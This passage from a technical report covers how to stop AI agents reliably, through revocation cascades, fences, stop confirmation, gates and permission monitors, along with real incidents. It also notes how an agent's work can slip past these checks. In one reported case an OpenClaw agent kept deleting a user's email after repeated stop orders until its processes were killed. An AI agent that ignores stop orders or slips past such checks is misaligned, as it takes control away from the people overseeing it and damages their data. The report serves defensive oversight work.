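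If B had never used the address checker, C and D would both need to stop. But if another company runs D, a cascade that follows only the provider's own records would stop C and miss D.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on LangGraph, one of the frameworks in Khan's study. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, for 500 runs, and recorded 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received authority from more than one other agent. They then simulated withdrawing 1,960 individual delegations:

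- VERA identified the right agents every time. In the 320 cases where a shared agent still had another source of authority, it kept that agent working.
- The tree cascade was right 35.7% of the time and stopped the shared agent in all 320 cases.
- A cascade limited to one organization was right 49.0% of the time. It missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the stop should have crossed into another organization.

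Liu and colleagues used VERA's own rule to define the right answer, so VERA's perfect score mostly shows that the software implements that rule. The other methods' failures are more informative, though the exact percentages depend on the workflows the researchers chose. Sharing seems to be common outside the tests. In code from 28 public LangGraph applications, 31 of 47 workflow graphs had a component with more than one incoming link.

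#### Checking another company's answer

The provider may not want to show customers its whole graph, and customers may not want to trust the provider's account of who has lost authority. VERA lets the provider send a smaller signed proof. The organization that delegates signs each delegation, and the organization that runs the receiving agent signs a complete list of the delegations it has accepted. The provider therefore can't make C appear cut off by leaving out the delegation from B, because the signed list would not match. The software rejected all 260 attempts to omit a delegation in the LangGraph tests, and all 500 revocations from unauthorized signers.

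For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding the affected agents took about two milliseconds and checking the proof took just under half a second. Services do this work when a revocation arrives rather than on every request, so it should add little to the stop delay.

#### Two customers withdrawing at once

Suppose customers A and B both end their tasks at noon. One program processes A's withdrawal and finds that C still has authority from B. Another processes B's withdrawal and finds that C still has authority from A. Each result is correct if only that withdrawal is considered, but if the provider simply combines them, C keeps running though neither customer still authorizes it.

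When a company withdraws two delegations together, the provider has to remove both before it looks for surviving paths. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when each withdrawal is worked out separately and the answers are combined. The combined answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of almost 40,000 random groups of two to four withdrawals. The groups were artificial, but companies do withdraw several delegations together when they respond to an incident.

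#### What VERA leaves open

VERA assumes that any one source of authority is enough. If a payment needs approval from both the finance manager and the fraud team, withdrawing either approval should stop it, so the provider needs a different rule. The calculation must also treat each permission separately. The other customer's approval lets the address checker read that customer's suppliers, but it doesn't justify letting the checker continue to read the invoice company's suppliers.

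A shared agent that keeps running also keeps its unfinished jobs. If the invoice agent sent the address checker a job at 11:58 and the checker hasn't started it, the job may still run after noon because the checker remains authorized. Each job therefore needs its own Mission identifier, and the checker should use a separate token for each customer's task. Zhu and Wang add to VERA's rule by requiring evidence that no effects from the withdrawn path can still arrive.

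Liu and colleagues leave delivery of the revocation to other systems. Like Piszczek, they calculate how much an agent could still do after a stop order by multiplying its rate of work by the delay. They define the delay as the credential's lifetime plus the delivery time. If the address checker completes one check every ten seconds, its tokens last five minutes, and the message takes 40 seconds to arrive, it could make up to 34 more checks for the invoice company after the manager's order.

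## Refusing late actions and confirming that the agent has stopped

Revoking tokens doesn't stop the 12:20 payment, because the worker that submits it uses its own valid credential. An operator who finds the job in time can delete it from the queue. A fence, which is a check at the service that carries out the action, makes that search unnecessary. It refuses any action authorized under a stopped task, regardless of which program submits it or what credential that program holds.

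### How a fence works

Each task has a number, often called an epoch, that rises when somebody stops the task. Everything the agent starts under the task carries the task's identifier and its number at that time. The service that performs the effect stores the lowest number it will accept for each task and refuses anything lower. Suppose the invoice task starts with the number 7:

| Time | Event | Lowest number the payment service accepts |
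|---|---|---|
| 09:40:00 | The agent queues the payment, labeled "invoice task, 7" | 7 |
| 12:00:00 | The manager stops the task, and its number rises to 8 | 7 |
| 12:00:02 | The payment service learns the new number | 8 |
| 12:20:00 | The worker submits the payment, and the service refuses it | 8 |

The worker's other payments carry the labels of other tasks, so they go out as usual.

The label has to stay with the job until it reaches the payment service, and the server that holds the task record should sign the label. Otherwise, a faulty agent could put a current number on an old job. The service must also refuse unlabeled jobs from any worker that handles agents' requests, or an agent could bypass the check by leaving the label out.

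For McGuinness's Missions, a list of stopped identifiers at the payment service would work as well as a number, because a revoked Mission can never become active again. A number is more useful if the same approval continues after a stop. For example, if a manager pauses a task, discards its queued work and restarts it, the service could use the number to refuse jobs from before the pause while accepting new ones under the same identifier.

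The worker could instead check the task's state itself before it sends the payment, but only if its developer wrote that check. *Nexus* (2026), which presents a system for running agents across cloud servers and devices, reports a test of programs with and without such a check. In each of 24 runs, the program had twelve stages, each of which added one entry to a record, and the testers requested cancellation after the third. Programs that checked for cancellation before each stage added nothing more. Programs without the check completed all twelve stages and added eight or nine entries after the system had responded to the cancellation.

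Even a worker that checks whether its task is active can act late. It might pass the check, stall for a minute while the manager stops the task, and then send the payment. The payment service can prevent this by comparing the numbers and accepting the payment in a single step.

#### Fences in distributed locks

Engineers first used fences with distributed locks, which allow only one program at a time to change a shared resource. In an example from the documentation of Hazelcast, a data platform, one program acquires the lock, receives the number 1, and then freezes for so long that it loses the lock. Another program acquires the lock with a higher number and sends that number to the service they share. When the first program resumes and sends its write, the service refuses it because its number is lower. Hazelcast partly credits the idea to *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed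 systems* (Burrows, 2006), which describes a lock service at Google.

A leftover worker resembles the frozen program, since it acts on authority that ended while it was waiting. When a lock changes hands, the new holder brings the higher number to the service. But a stopped task may have no successor to do this, so somebody has to send the new number to every service. Each service keeps accepting the old number until the new one arrives, so a fence has the same delivery problem as any other stop signal.

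#### What happens to earlier actions

A fence doesn't cancel anything the service accepted before installing it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026), a paper on spending limits shared among agents, gives two rules that are useful here.

A late request may be a retry of an action the service has already accepted. If the service accepted a payment at 11:59 but the confirmation was lost, the worker may try again at 12:05. The service can return the result it recorded the first time, which avoids both a second payment and a refusal that would wrongly suggest the payment failed.

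The company can't safely give a stopped task's unspent money to another task until the fence is in place and every old operation has a final status. Otherwise, a late charge could spend the same money twice.

#### Where a company could put one

Agent protocols and frameworks offer few places to block a late action. *Airlock* (2026), which presents a system for containing faults in groups of agents, compares their built-in controls. A2A, the protocol for giving work to other vendors' agents, has no control that the operator can use, although the receiving agent may reject a task. Microsoft's AutoGen lets a developer add code that drops a message before delivery. CrewAI can run a check before each tool call, but the call still goes ahead after some errors in that check.

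These controls are all part of the agent's own software, so they don't cover a separate payment worker. The payment service is the better place to refuse late payments. A company that can't change the service could put a small program in front of it to refuse them, and block every other route to the service.

### Confirming a stop across several services

Each fence protects only one service, so to know that the whole task has stopped, the operator needs to combine evidence from every service the task could reach. Zhu and Wang call the goal "root-scoped quiescence", where the root is the original approval. A task has reached it when no service will accept a new effect under the old number and the operator can account for every effect accepted earlier.

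Their protocol works like this:

1. The server that holds the task record raises the task's number. In the same step, it saves a list of every service and message route the task could use, and of every message already sent between services.
2. From that moment, it refuses to issue, renew, delegate or widen any permission under the old number.
3. Each service that can perform an effect installs a fence.
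4. Each service accounts for every carrier that depended on the task.
5. Every message on the list gets a final status.
6. Each service signs a report, and a separate program checks and combines the reports.

The services will install their fences at slightly different times. Suppose the manager stops the task at 12:00:00, a payment arrives at 12:00:03, and the payment service installs its fence at 12:00:04. The service accepts the payment, which Zhu and Wang allow as long as the service later signs a receipt showing that the payment came before the fence. The service's own log determines the order, so different companies' clocks don't have to agree. The stop delay is three seconds, measured from the manager's stop to the payment.

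A carrier is settled if it has ended, if a fence now blocks it, or if all its effects came before the fence and have receipts. A request to cancel a job doesn't settle the job.

#### Work that another approval also supports

A carrier can also continue under a different approval. If the invoice company and the address checker's other customer have both authorized the same check, the provider may keep the job by switching it in one step to the other customer's current approval, without changing or widening the work.

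To apply this rule, the provider needs a record of who granted what. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a data export before its organization revokes a grant. The export may go ahead if a separate grant also supports it, but not if it depended entirely on the revoked one. Everyone's permissions look identical in the two cases before the revocation, so a list of current permissions can't show whether the export may go ahead.

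Software with access to the full record should make this decision, because a language model working from a summary can easily get it wrong. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models pairs of such cases with opposite correct answers. With only a short extract of the history, the models got both answers right in at most two of 16 pairs. When the researchers added the correct decision from a trusted source, the models got 15 or 16 pairs right.

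#### Two empty queues and a payment in transit

Reports from individual services can all be true and still give the wrong overall picture. Suppose the company's job queue sends a payment request to an outside payment provider just before the manager's order:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:59:58 | The company's queue sends the payment request |
| 12:00:00 | The manager stops the task |
| 12:00:02 | The company's queue reports that it is empty |
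| 12:00:03 | The payment provider reports that its incoming queue is empty |
| 12:00:05 | The request reaches the payment provider |

Both reports are accurate, but between 11:59:58 and 12:00:05 the request was in neither queue. An operator who relied on the reports would declare the task stopped at 12:00:03. If the provider has no fence to reject the late request, the payment then goes out.

Zhu and Wang's protocol gives every message its own identifier. The company's report would include a record of sending message 881, and the provider's would have to include a record of accepting it, refusing it at a fence, or letting it expire under an enforced deadline. At 12:00:03 the provider has no such record, so the combined reports show that something is missing.

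Comparing totals isn't enough. If the company sent one message and the provider received a different one, the totals would still match.

#### Stopped, not stopped, or cannot tell

The program that combines the reports gives one of three verdicts. In Zhu and Wang's terms, these are "quiescent", "not quiescent" and "indeterminate". For the invoice agent, they might come out like this:

| Combined evidence | Verdict |
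|---|---|
| Every fence is in place, and every carrier and message has a final status | Stopped |
| The payment job is still waiting, and nothing blocks it | Not stopped |
| The customer-records provider hasn't replied, and nothing else is open | Cannot tell |
| The payment job is still waiting, and the provider hasn't replied | Not stopped |

In the last row, the known live job decides the verdict, because no reply from the provider could change it.

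A verdict of "cannot tell" changes only if new evidence arrives, even when the customer-records provider has not responded for an hour. This is inconvenient because one unreachable company can block confirmation indefinitely, but the alternative is to treat a broken connection as proof that the agent has stopped.

#### How well Zhu and Wang tested it

Zhu and Wang tested their software on 17 prepared cases. In the central comparison, a separate worker process confirmed that it had scheduled an effect. The test program then sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged before attempting the effect anyway.

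| What the controller did | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Sent a cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Also raised the task's number and stopped issuing permissions | 1 of 1 |
| Also installed a fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also refused the late effect in one case where the software had restarted and in another where a process was using information from before the stop. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 outcomes and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had falsified.

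The whole test ran locally without a real provider, and the "effects" were harmless entries that the software accepted or refused. With one or two runs of each kind, the results show that the mechanism works as designed in those cases, but not how often real agents produce late effects or how long confirmation would take across five companies.

The claim that the protocol works across providers depends on a mathematical proof that assumes the saved list is complete and every service reports accurately. The list is probably the weakest point in practice. If nobody knew the agent could send text messages through a marketing tool, the tool wouldn't be on the list, and the verdict could be "stopped" while messages were still going out.

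### SoundGate, a gate outside the agent's software

A company doesn't need its providers' help to control what leaves its own systems. SoundGate, the program that Khan built to repair the failures found in agent frameworks, runs separately from the agent and decides whether each action may proceed. A tool submits the action with two labels, one for the run and one for the action itself, such as "refund for order 1182". SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

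1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has already rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release, so the gate blocks a leftover thread's next action even if the thread keeps computing after a cancellation. The second rule works only if a retry uses the same label as the original, so a tool that generates a new label for each attempt could still pay twice.

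Khan reports that SoundGate blocked every failure it was meant to repair in the six frameworks. The cost is small:

| Test | Typical delay per action |
|---|---|
| Gate keeps its records in memory | About 53 microseconds |
| Gate saves each decision to disk before replying | About 7 to 11 milliseconds |
| Simulated customer-service tasks | 1.1 milliseconds |

In the customer-service test, the gate approved all 20 actions that changed something, so it didn't interfere with legitimate work, though the sample is small. A delay of a few milliseconds hardly matters for a payment.

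#### Making sure nothing goes around the gate

SoundGate works only if every effect passes through it. Connecting a Python tool to the gate takes 22 lines of code, but finding every tool that needs connecting is harder. If a developer misses one, that tool can bypass the gate, and people might not notice.

Khan therefore also tested operating-system restrictions that let the tools connect only to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to reach an outside service. Khan implemented these network rules only on Linux, and they don't cover actions such as writing to a shared file, which need further restrictions. The tools also can't contact the payment service, even after a payment is released, so a company using this arrangement would need a trusted program to send released payments.

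It is easy to put a gate in the wrong place, as the 12:20 payment shows. If SoundGate checks only the agent's request to queue the payment, it releases that request at 09:40 and never checks the payment itself. The worker has to submit the payment to the gate at 12:20, labeled as part of the invoice agent's run.

#### After the gate has released an action

SoundGate can't recall an action it has released. A tool might receive a release at 11:59:59, stall for a minute, and send the payment at 12:01. This is the same problem as the frozen lock holder, and only a check at the payment service would catch it. For large payments, a company should have both SoundGate and a check at the payment service.

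Some actions also have several stages. For example, a shop may reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later. The gate can check each stage separately, but if a person approves the reservation and rejects the collection, the reservation stays in place until somebody releases it.

If a tool can't reach the gate, it must not act. Khan also tried a version that runs on three servers. After the testers killed the leading server, another took over within 1.9 seconds and still refused to repeat an action the first had released.

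### Withdrawing permission when a subtask ends

A stop is easier to confirm if the agent has few permissions left when it is told to stop. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a monitor for coding agents that withdraws temporary permissions as soon as the part of the task that needed them ends.

In one example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry the change into a second. It starts with access to the first file only:

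1. The agent requests access to the second file.
2. PORTICO checks the request against rules written before the task began and gives the agent a temporary handle, a reference that works only for that file and that part of the task.
3. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
4. The tests pass, and PORTICO cancels the handle.
5. If the agent tries the handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

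The agent can't end or extend this access by announcing that it has finished. PORTICO relies on trusted events, such as the result of tests that PORTICO itself launched, a change of workflow phase, or an order from an authenticated person.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read the file again, PORTICO refused every time, and the other version allowed it every time. In a separate test of six late writes, PORTICO allowed none and the other version allowed all of them.

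The results split so cleanly because the comparison system could not withdraw permissions. They confirm that closing a permission works and has no downside on those tasks, but they don't show how often an agent would misuse an old permission on its own.

On other tasks, agents finished less often under PORTICO. In a larger set of coding tasks, many of which required extra access partway through, agents completed 161 of 185 runs under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools. In a further test on real software projects, they succeeded in 31 of 42 cases under PORTICO and in all 42 under a version that left permissions open. Some permissions closed too early, and some agents didn't ask for them again.

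PORTICO has the same limitations as SoundGate. It covers only tools that go through it, and an action already under way when a permission closes may still finish unless the system checks the permission again just before the action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro's tests avoided the second problem by handling one request at a time.

A similar monitor could withdraw the invoice agent's access to the customer records at 11:40, when the agent finishes updating them. If the monitor handled all the agent's requests to that provider, the token that lasts until 12:50 would be useless to the agent by the time the manager gave the order.

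### Judging a claim that an agent has stopped

A quiet log is tempting evidence, since an agent that does nothing looks the same as one that can't do anything. Zhou and Zhang recommend that evaluations of agent permissions examine the unauthorized effects that remain possible as well as the agent's observed behavior. The same standard suits a stop. Someone who has to accept or reject a vendor's claim could use this checklist:

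| Question | Good evidence | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Which task ended, and when? | The task's identifier, its new state or number, and the time of the order | A message that "the agent is off" |
| Can the agent get new permissions? | The server refuses a test renewal and a test delegation | A successful reply to the revocation of one token |
| Will each service refuse late effects? | The service refuses a harmless test action labeled with the old number | Process exit, or an acknowledgement of the stop message |
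| What happened to each carrier? | A final status for every token, connection, job, timer and sub-agent | An acknowledged cancellation |
| Is anything in transit? | A matching record for every message sent | Empty queues at both ends |
| Why is shared work still running? | The other current approval that now covers it | A statement that someone else also uses the agent |
| What got through before the fences? | A list of effects with a receipt for each | A log with no errors |
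| Who checked? | A person or program that works from the services' own records | The agent's own report |

A company can collect most of this for its own services from logs and test requests, even without Zhu and Wang's protocol. The test in the third row will also show if a service has no fence, because the action will succeed.

#### When a provider can supply no evidence

Some providers have no fence, no receipts and no way to look up unfinished work. An outside observer can't see whether such a provider has dropped the invoice agent's work or will carry it out in an hour. Zhu and Wang prove that no method can use the remaining evidence to reliably distinguish these cases, so the verdict for that provider has to be "cannot tell".

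If the customer-records provider enforces token expiry times, the agent's known token stops working at 12:50, plus any clock leeway. But a bulk update that the provider accepted at 11:55 and scheduled for the evening could still run after the token expires. The operator should ask the provider about such jobs, check the records the next morning, and keep the incident open until then.

It is better to deal with this before giving an agent access. A company can let an agent read a catalogue from a provider that offers no evidence that the agent has stopped, but let it make payments and deletions only through services that can refuse late requests or at least report what they have accepted.

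#### Effects that are already committed

Confirmation that an agent has stopped includes a list of its actions. If the payment service accepted a payment at 12:00:03, one second before its fence began blocking the agent's requests, the list should include the payment and its receipt, and the stop is still valid.

Somebody then has to decide whether to reverse each one. The fence would block a refund under the old invoice task, so the manager has to approve refunds as a new task, which probably should not go to the same agent.

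## Cases in which revoked or cancelled systems kept acting

Most of the failures so far come from specifications, laboratory tests and the invented invoice agent. Users and security researchers have also found them in working products. The cases below have three different causes, and each needs a different repair:

- Someone has revoked a credential, but the revocation hasn't reached every service that accepts it.
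- Work continues because nothing checks again whether it is still allowed.
- Somebody tells an agent to stop, and it carries on with credentials that nobody has revoked.

Only the first two are failures of credentials. In the third, the credentials work as they should, and the mistake is relying on the agent to obey.

### Thirteen reports from users of agent frameworks

Khan tested six agent frameworks in the laboratory and also looked for the same failures in their public issue trackers, where users report bugs. An initial collection contained 11 reports in which an approval or resume control had actually failed, which Khan kept separate from three reports with a related cause and six items that were only questions or general write-ups. A wider search, with six queries on each framework's tracker, produced 130 candidates. After reading the full threads, Khan added only two to the count.

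| Failure | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approval pause | 5 | The software mishandles several approval requests that are open at once |
| Repetition on resume | 6 | A resumed run starts again from the beginning |
| Work after cancellation | 2 | A step runs to its end after somebody cancels the run |

The two cancellation reports are the closest to the invoice agent's case. In one, part of a LangGraph workflow didn't stop when it received the cancellation signal. In the other, a LlamaIndex step ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. Khan's own test of LlamaIndex had found the same behavior. Khan gives no durations or losses for either report. Revoking a task record would not have stopped such a step unless it needed a new token before it finished. A gate or fence that checked each action could have blocked the step's effects.

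The evidence on approval pauses is weaker. None of the five users reported an action going ahead while they were still deciding, so the evidence for that failure comes from Khan's experiments. Khan suggests that people may not realize an email went out before they rejected it, or may blame the email tool.

The total of 13 is a lower bound because it includes only failures that somebody noticed, posted publicly and described in words the searches could find. It doesn't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many runs went well. Most of the reports concern LangGraph, but LangGraph has the largest public tracker, so the reports don't show that it is less reliable than the others.

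LangGraph's maintainers have fixed some of this. They merged a fix for single approval requests and closed three related bugs together in January 2026. In July, the general problem with simultaneous requests was still open as a proposed enhancement.

Khan left out one other LangGraph report because Khan had filed it. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated a completed step and its outside effects, but another machine didn't. Several other developers reproduced the duplicated action. A company that tests crash recovery on only one machine could easily miss the problem.

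### Google API keys that worked after deletion

In tests by the security company Aikido, Google kept accepting deleted API keys for a median of about 16 minutes, although it tells users in its console that a deleted key can no longer make requests (Leon, *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*). The time ranged from almost 8 minutes to almost 23 across ten trials. In each trial, the testers created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests per second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

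One minute after deletion, 79% of requests using the keys still succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. In a separate set of five trials, requests from Southeast Asia typically succeeded 22% of the time before the keys stopped working entirely, compared with about 49% for requests from the eastern United States and western Europe. Leon's explanation is that a deletion reaches different Google servers at different times.

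One refused request is weak evidence that a deleted key has stopped working. If 5% of requests still succeed and each reaches a server at random, an operator would need about 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the key work at least once. Leon recommends assuming that the key works for 30 minutes after deletion and watching the console for its use during that time. The console groups failed requests from all deleted keys under one label, so the operator can't use it to tell which old key a leftover program is still trying.

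Nobody lost data in these tests, and Google closed Aikido's report as "won't fix". As Leon understands it, the company considers the delay a known property of the system and not a security problem. But Google revoked other credentials much faster, taking about five seconds for service account keys, which are meant for programs, and about a minute for a newer type of key for Gemini, Google's AI model. A company would therefore avoid most of the delay by giving its agent a service account key.

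Leon cites earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that a deleted AWS access key kept working for about four seconds, long enough to create new credentials. The new credentials keep working after the old key stops, so the stop delay lasts until somebody finds them. Blocking the creation of new credentials before deleting old ones, as in the revocation procedure described earlier, would prevent this if the block took effect in time.

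A task record would have made no difference in either case, because static keys don't derive from one.

### Replaced passwords in Windows Remote Desktop

Google's servers eventually stop accepting a deleted key, but a Windows computer may accept an old password indefinitely. In 2025 the security researcher Daniel Wade told Microsoft that Remote Desktop, which lets a person or program control a Windows computer over a network, still accepted passwords that users had replaced.

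According to heise online's *Windows log-in possible via RDP with revoked passwords*, Windows checks the password online the first time a user logs in with a Microsoft or Azure account. It then stores a protected copy on the computer and checks later Remote Desktop logins against it. Changing the password online doesn't update the copy. In some cases an older password worked and a newer one didn't.

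The old password has no fixed expiry date. heise online doesn't report any break-in that used an old password, but people often change a password because somebody else has it. A login checked against the stored copy also skips multifactor authentication and the company's online access rules.

Microsoft calls this a design decision that ensures at least one user can log in however long the computer has been offline. It considered changing the code after an earlier report in 2023 but decided that this could break features many applications use. It has no plans to change the code now, but it has added a warning to *Windows logon scenarios*, its reference article for administrators, that the old password still works on the local machine. Will Dormann, another security researcher, objects that most administrators won't notice the warning and that it doesn't explain how to protect Remote Desktop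 after somebody has compromised an account.

Microsoft's reason makes sense for somebody using a laptop without an internet connection. It is less convincing for Remote Desktop, because a computer that accepts a remote login is on a network and can often check the password online. Windows could use the stored copy only when it can't make that check.

Changing an agent's password may not be enough to lock it out if it operates a Windows desktop. The operator should also turn off remote access on the computer itself, end any open session, and confirm that the old password no longer works. Revoking a task record wouldn't help, because the computer checks passwords without contacting a server.

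### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift, an AI chatbot owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, runs on other companies' websites. It held OAuth tokens for those companies' other services, such as Salesforce, where many keep customer records. In 2025 a thief copied those tokens. Salesloft then had the same problem as someone trying to stop an agent that has access to systems at hundreds of companies, although the chatbot hadn't malfunctioned.

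Salesloft's *Trust Center* traces the theft to an intruder who entered the company's code repositories between March and June 2025 and then reached Drift's cloud systems, where the tokens were. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give Google's account of what followed, and Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, published its own timeline. Together they show how the revocation proceeded:

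| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 August | Earliest known theft from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The thief uses separate tokens, for Drift Email, to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 17 August | The thief copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 August | Salesloft and Salesforce notify Cloudflare |
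| 25 August | Cloudflare disables Drift's account and revokes its client credentials |
| 28 August | Google confirms the theft of the Drift Email tokens and announces that it has revoked them |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

The thief had 12 days before anyone revoked a token. The revocation on 20 August disabled every customer's Salesforce connection at once, and neither Google nor Cloudflare reports any theft from Salesforce after that date. Cloudflare's measures five days later were still reasonable, because it couldn't be sure the vendors had blocked every means of access.

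But the revocation didn't cover Drift's other connections. Salesloft told customers that day that they weren't affected if they didn't connect Drift to Salesforce, and asked the others to reconnect. As Krebs on Security (2025) points out, the notice gave no sign that the tokens had already been stolen. The Drift Email tokens stayed valid for about another week, which left customers exposed, but no further theft is documented from that week. The only use of these tokens that Google describes was on 9 August.

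Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens centrally, but some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which they had to revoke themselves at each service. On 5 September Salesloft was still urging them to do so. The delay for those keys depended on how quickly each customer acted, so no single figure describes how long revocation took across all customers.

The security news site teiss puts the total stolen at 1.5 billion Salesforce records from roughly 760 companies. At Cloudflare, the final export took just over three minutes, so a token that expired after five minutes could still have allowed it. The stolen support cases contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, and Cloudflare replaced them all, though it found no suspicious use of them.

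According to teiss, an extortion group claimed in November 2025 that it had used secrets from the Drift theft to enter another 285 Salesforce accounts. If the claim is true, some of the other stolen secrets still worked about three months after Drift's own tokens were revoked.

The first step of the revocation procedure, listing everything Drift held at every service, would have brought the email tokens into the response on 20 August. A task record covering all of Drift's connections could have done the same if Google and the other services had checked it. The record would have made no difference before 20 August, because nobody knew there was a reason to end the task, and it wouldn't have covered secrets that customers had typed into support cases.

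Services might have prevented much of the theft by accepting Drift's tokens only from known network addresses. Salesloft stated that all genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses, and the thief connected from others, so the services would probably have refused the thief's requests. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions for connections between vendors.

### An OpenClaw agent that carried on deleting email

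In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence group, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until told to. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account of what went wrong. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's limits. Compaction removed the instruction.

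At 6:00 PM, Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 to stop again, in capital letters. The agent kept running commands to clear out old mail. Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the Mac mini hosting it. In a later message to the agent, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she wrote that it had stopped only when she killed all the processes on that computer.

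The agent therefore continued for at least two minutes after the first order. Yue said, including in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that the agent deleted emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only that it tried to.

Nobody had revoked the agent's access, so the mail service still accepted its commands. Compaction explains why the agent lost the original instruction, but not why the later messages had no effect. The software may have held them until the current run finished, or the model may have received them and carried on. Somebody watching from a phone couldn't tell which had happened, and in either case would have to cut off the agent by other means.

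Killing the processes worked because they were all on one computer that Yue could reach, but read-only access would have been a better safeguard. Yue wanted suggestions, which the agent could have made without permission to delete anything. Losing the instruction would then have done little harm. The agent later apologized and promised not to do it again, but the next compaction could remove that promise from the conversation, just as an earlier one removed the instruction.

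A task record alone might not have helped in time. The exchange lasted about three minutes, so a five-minute token issued just before it began would still have been valid when it ended. Yue would have needed a way to revoke the task from the phone and a mail service that checked the task's state before each deletion.

### The cases by cause

The table includes only the two cancellation reports from Khan's 13, since the other 11 concern approval pauses and repeated steps.

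| Case | Cause | How long it lasted | Would ending a task record have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework steps after cancellation | Work never rechecked | In one report, until the step finished | No, unless the step needed a new token |
| Deleted Google API keys | Revocation hadn't spread | About 8 to 23 minutes | No, static keys don't derive from it |
| Deleted AWS access key | Revocation hadn't spread | About 4 seconds, or longer if the key created new credentials | No, for the same reason |
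| Remote Desktop passwords | Work never rechecked | No fixed limit | No, the computer relies on its own copy |
| Salesloft Drift tokens | Revocation hadn't reached every service | About 8 more days for Drift Email; varied by customer for API keys | Not before the theft was discovered; afterwards, only at services that checked the record |
| OpenClaw inbox | Agent disregarded an instruction | At least 2 minutes | Only with a live check at the mail service |
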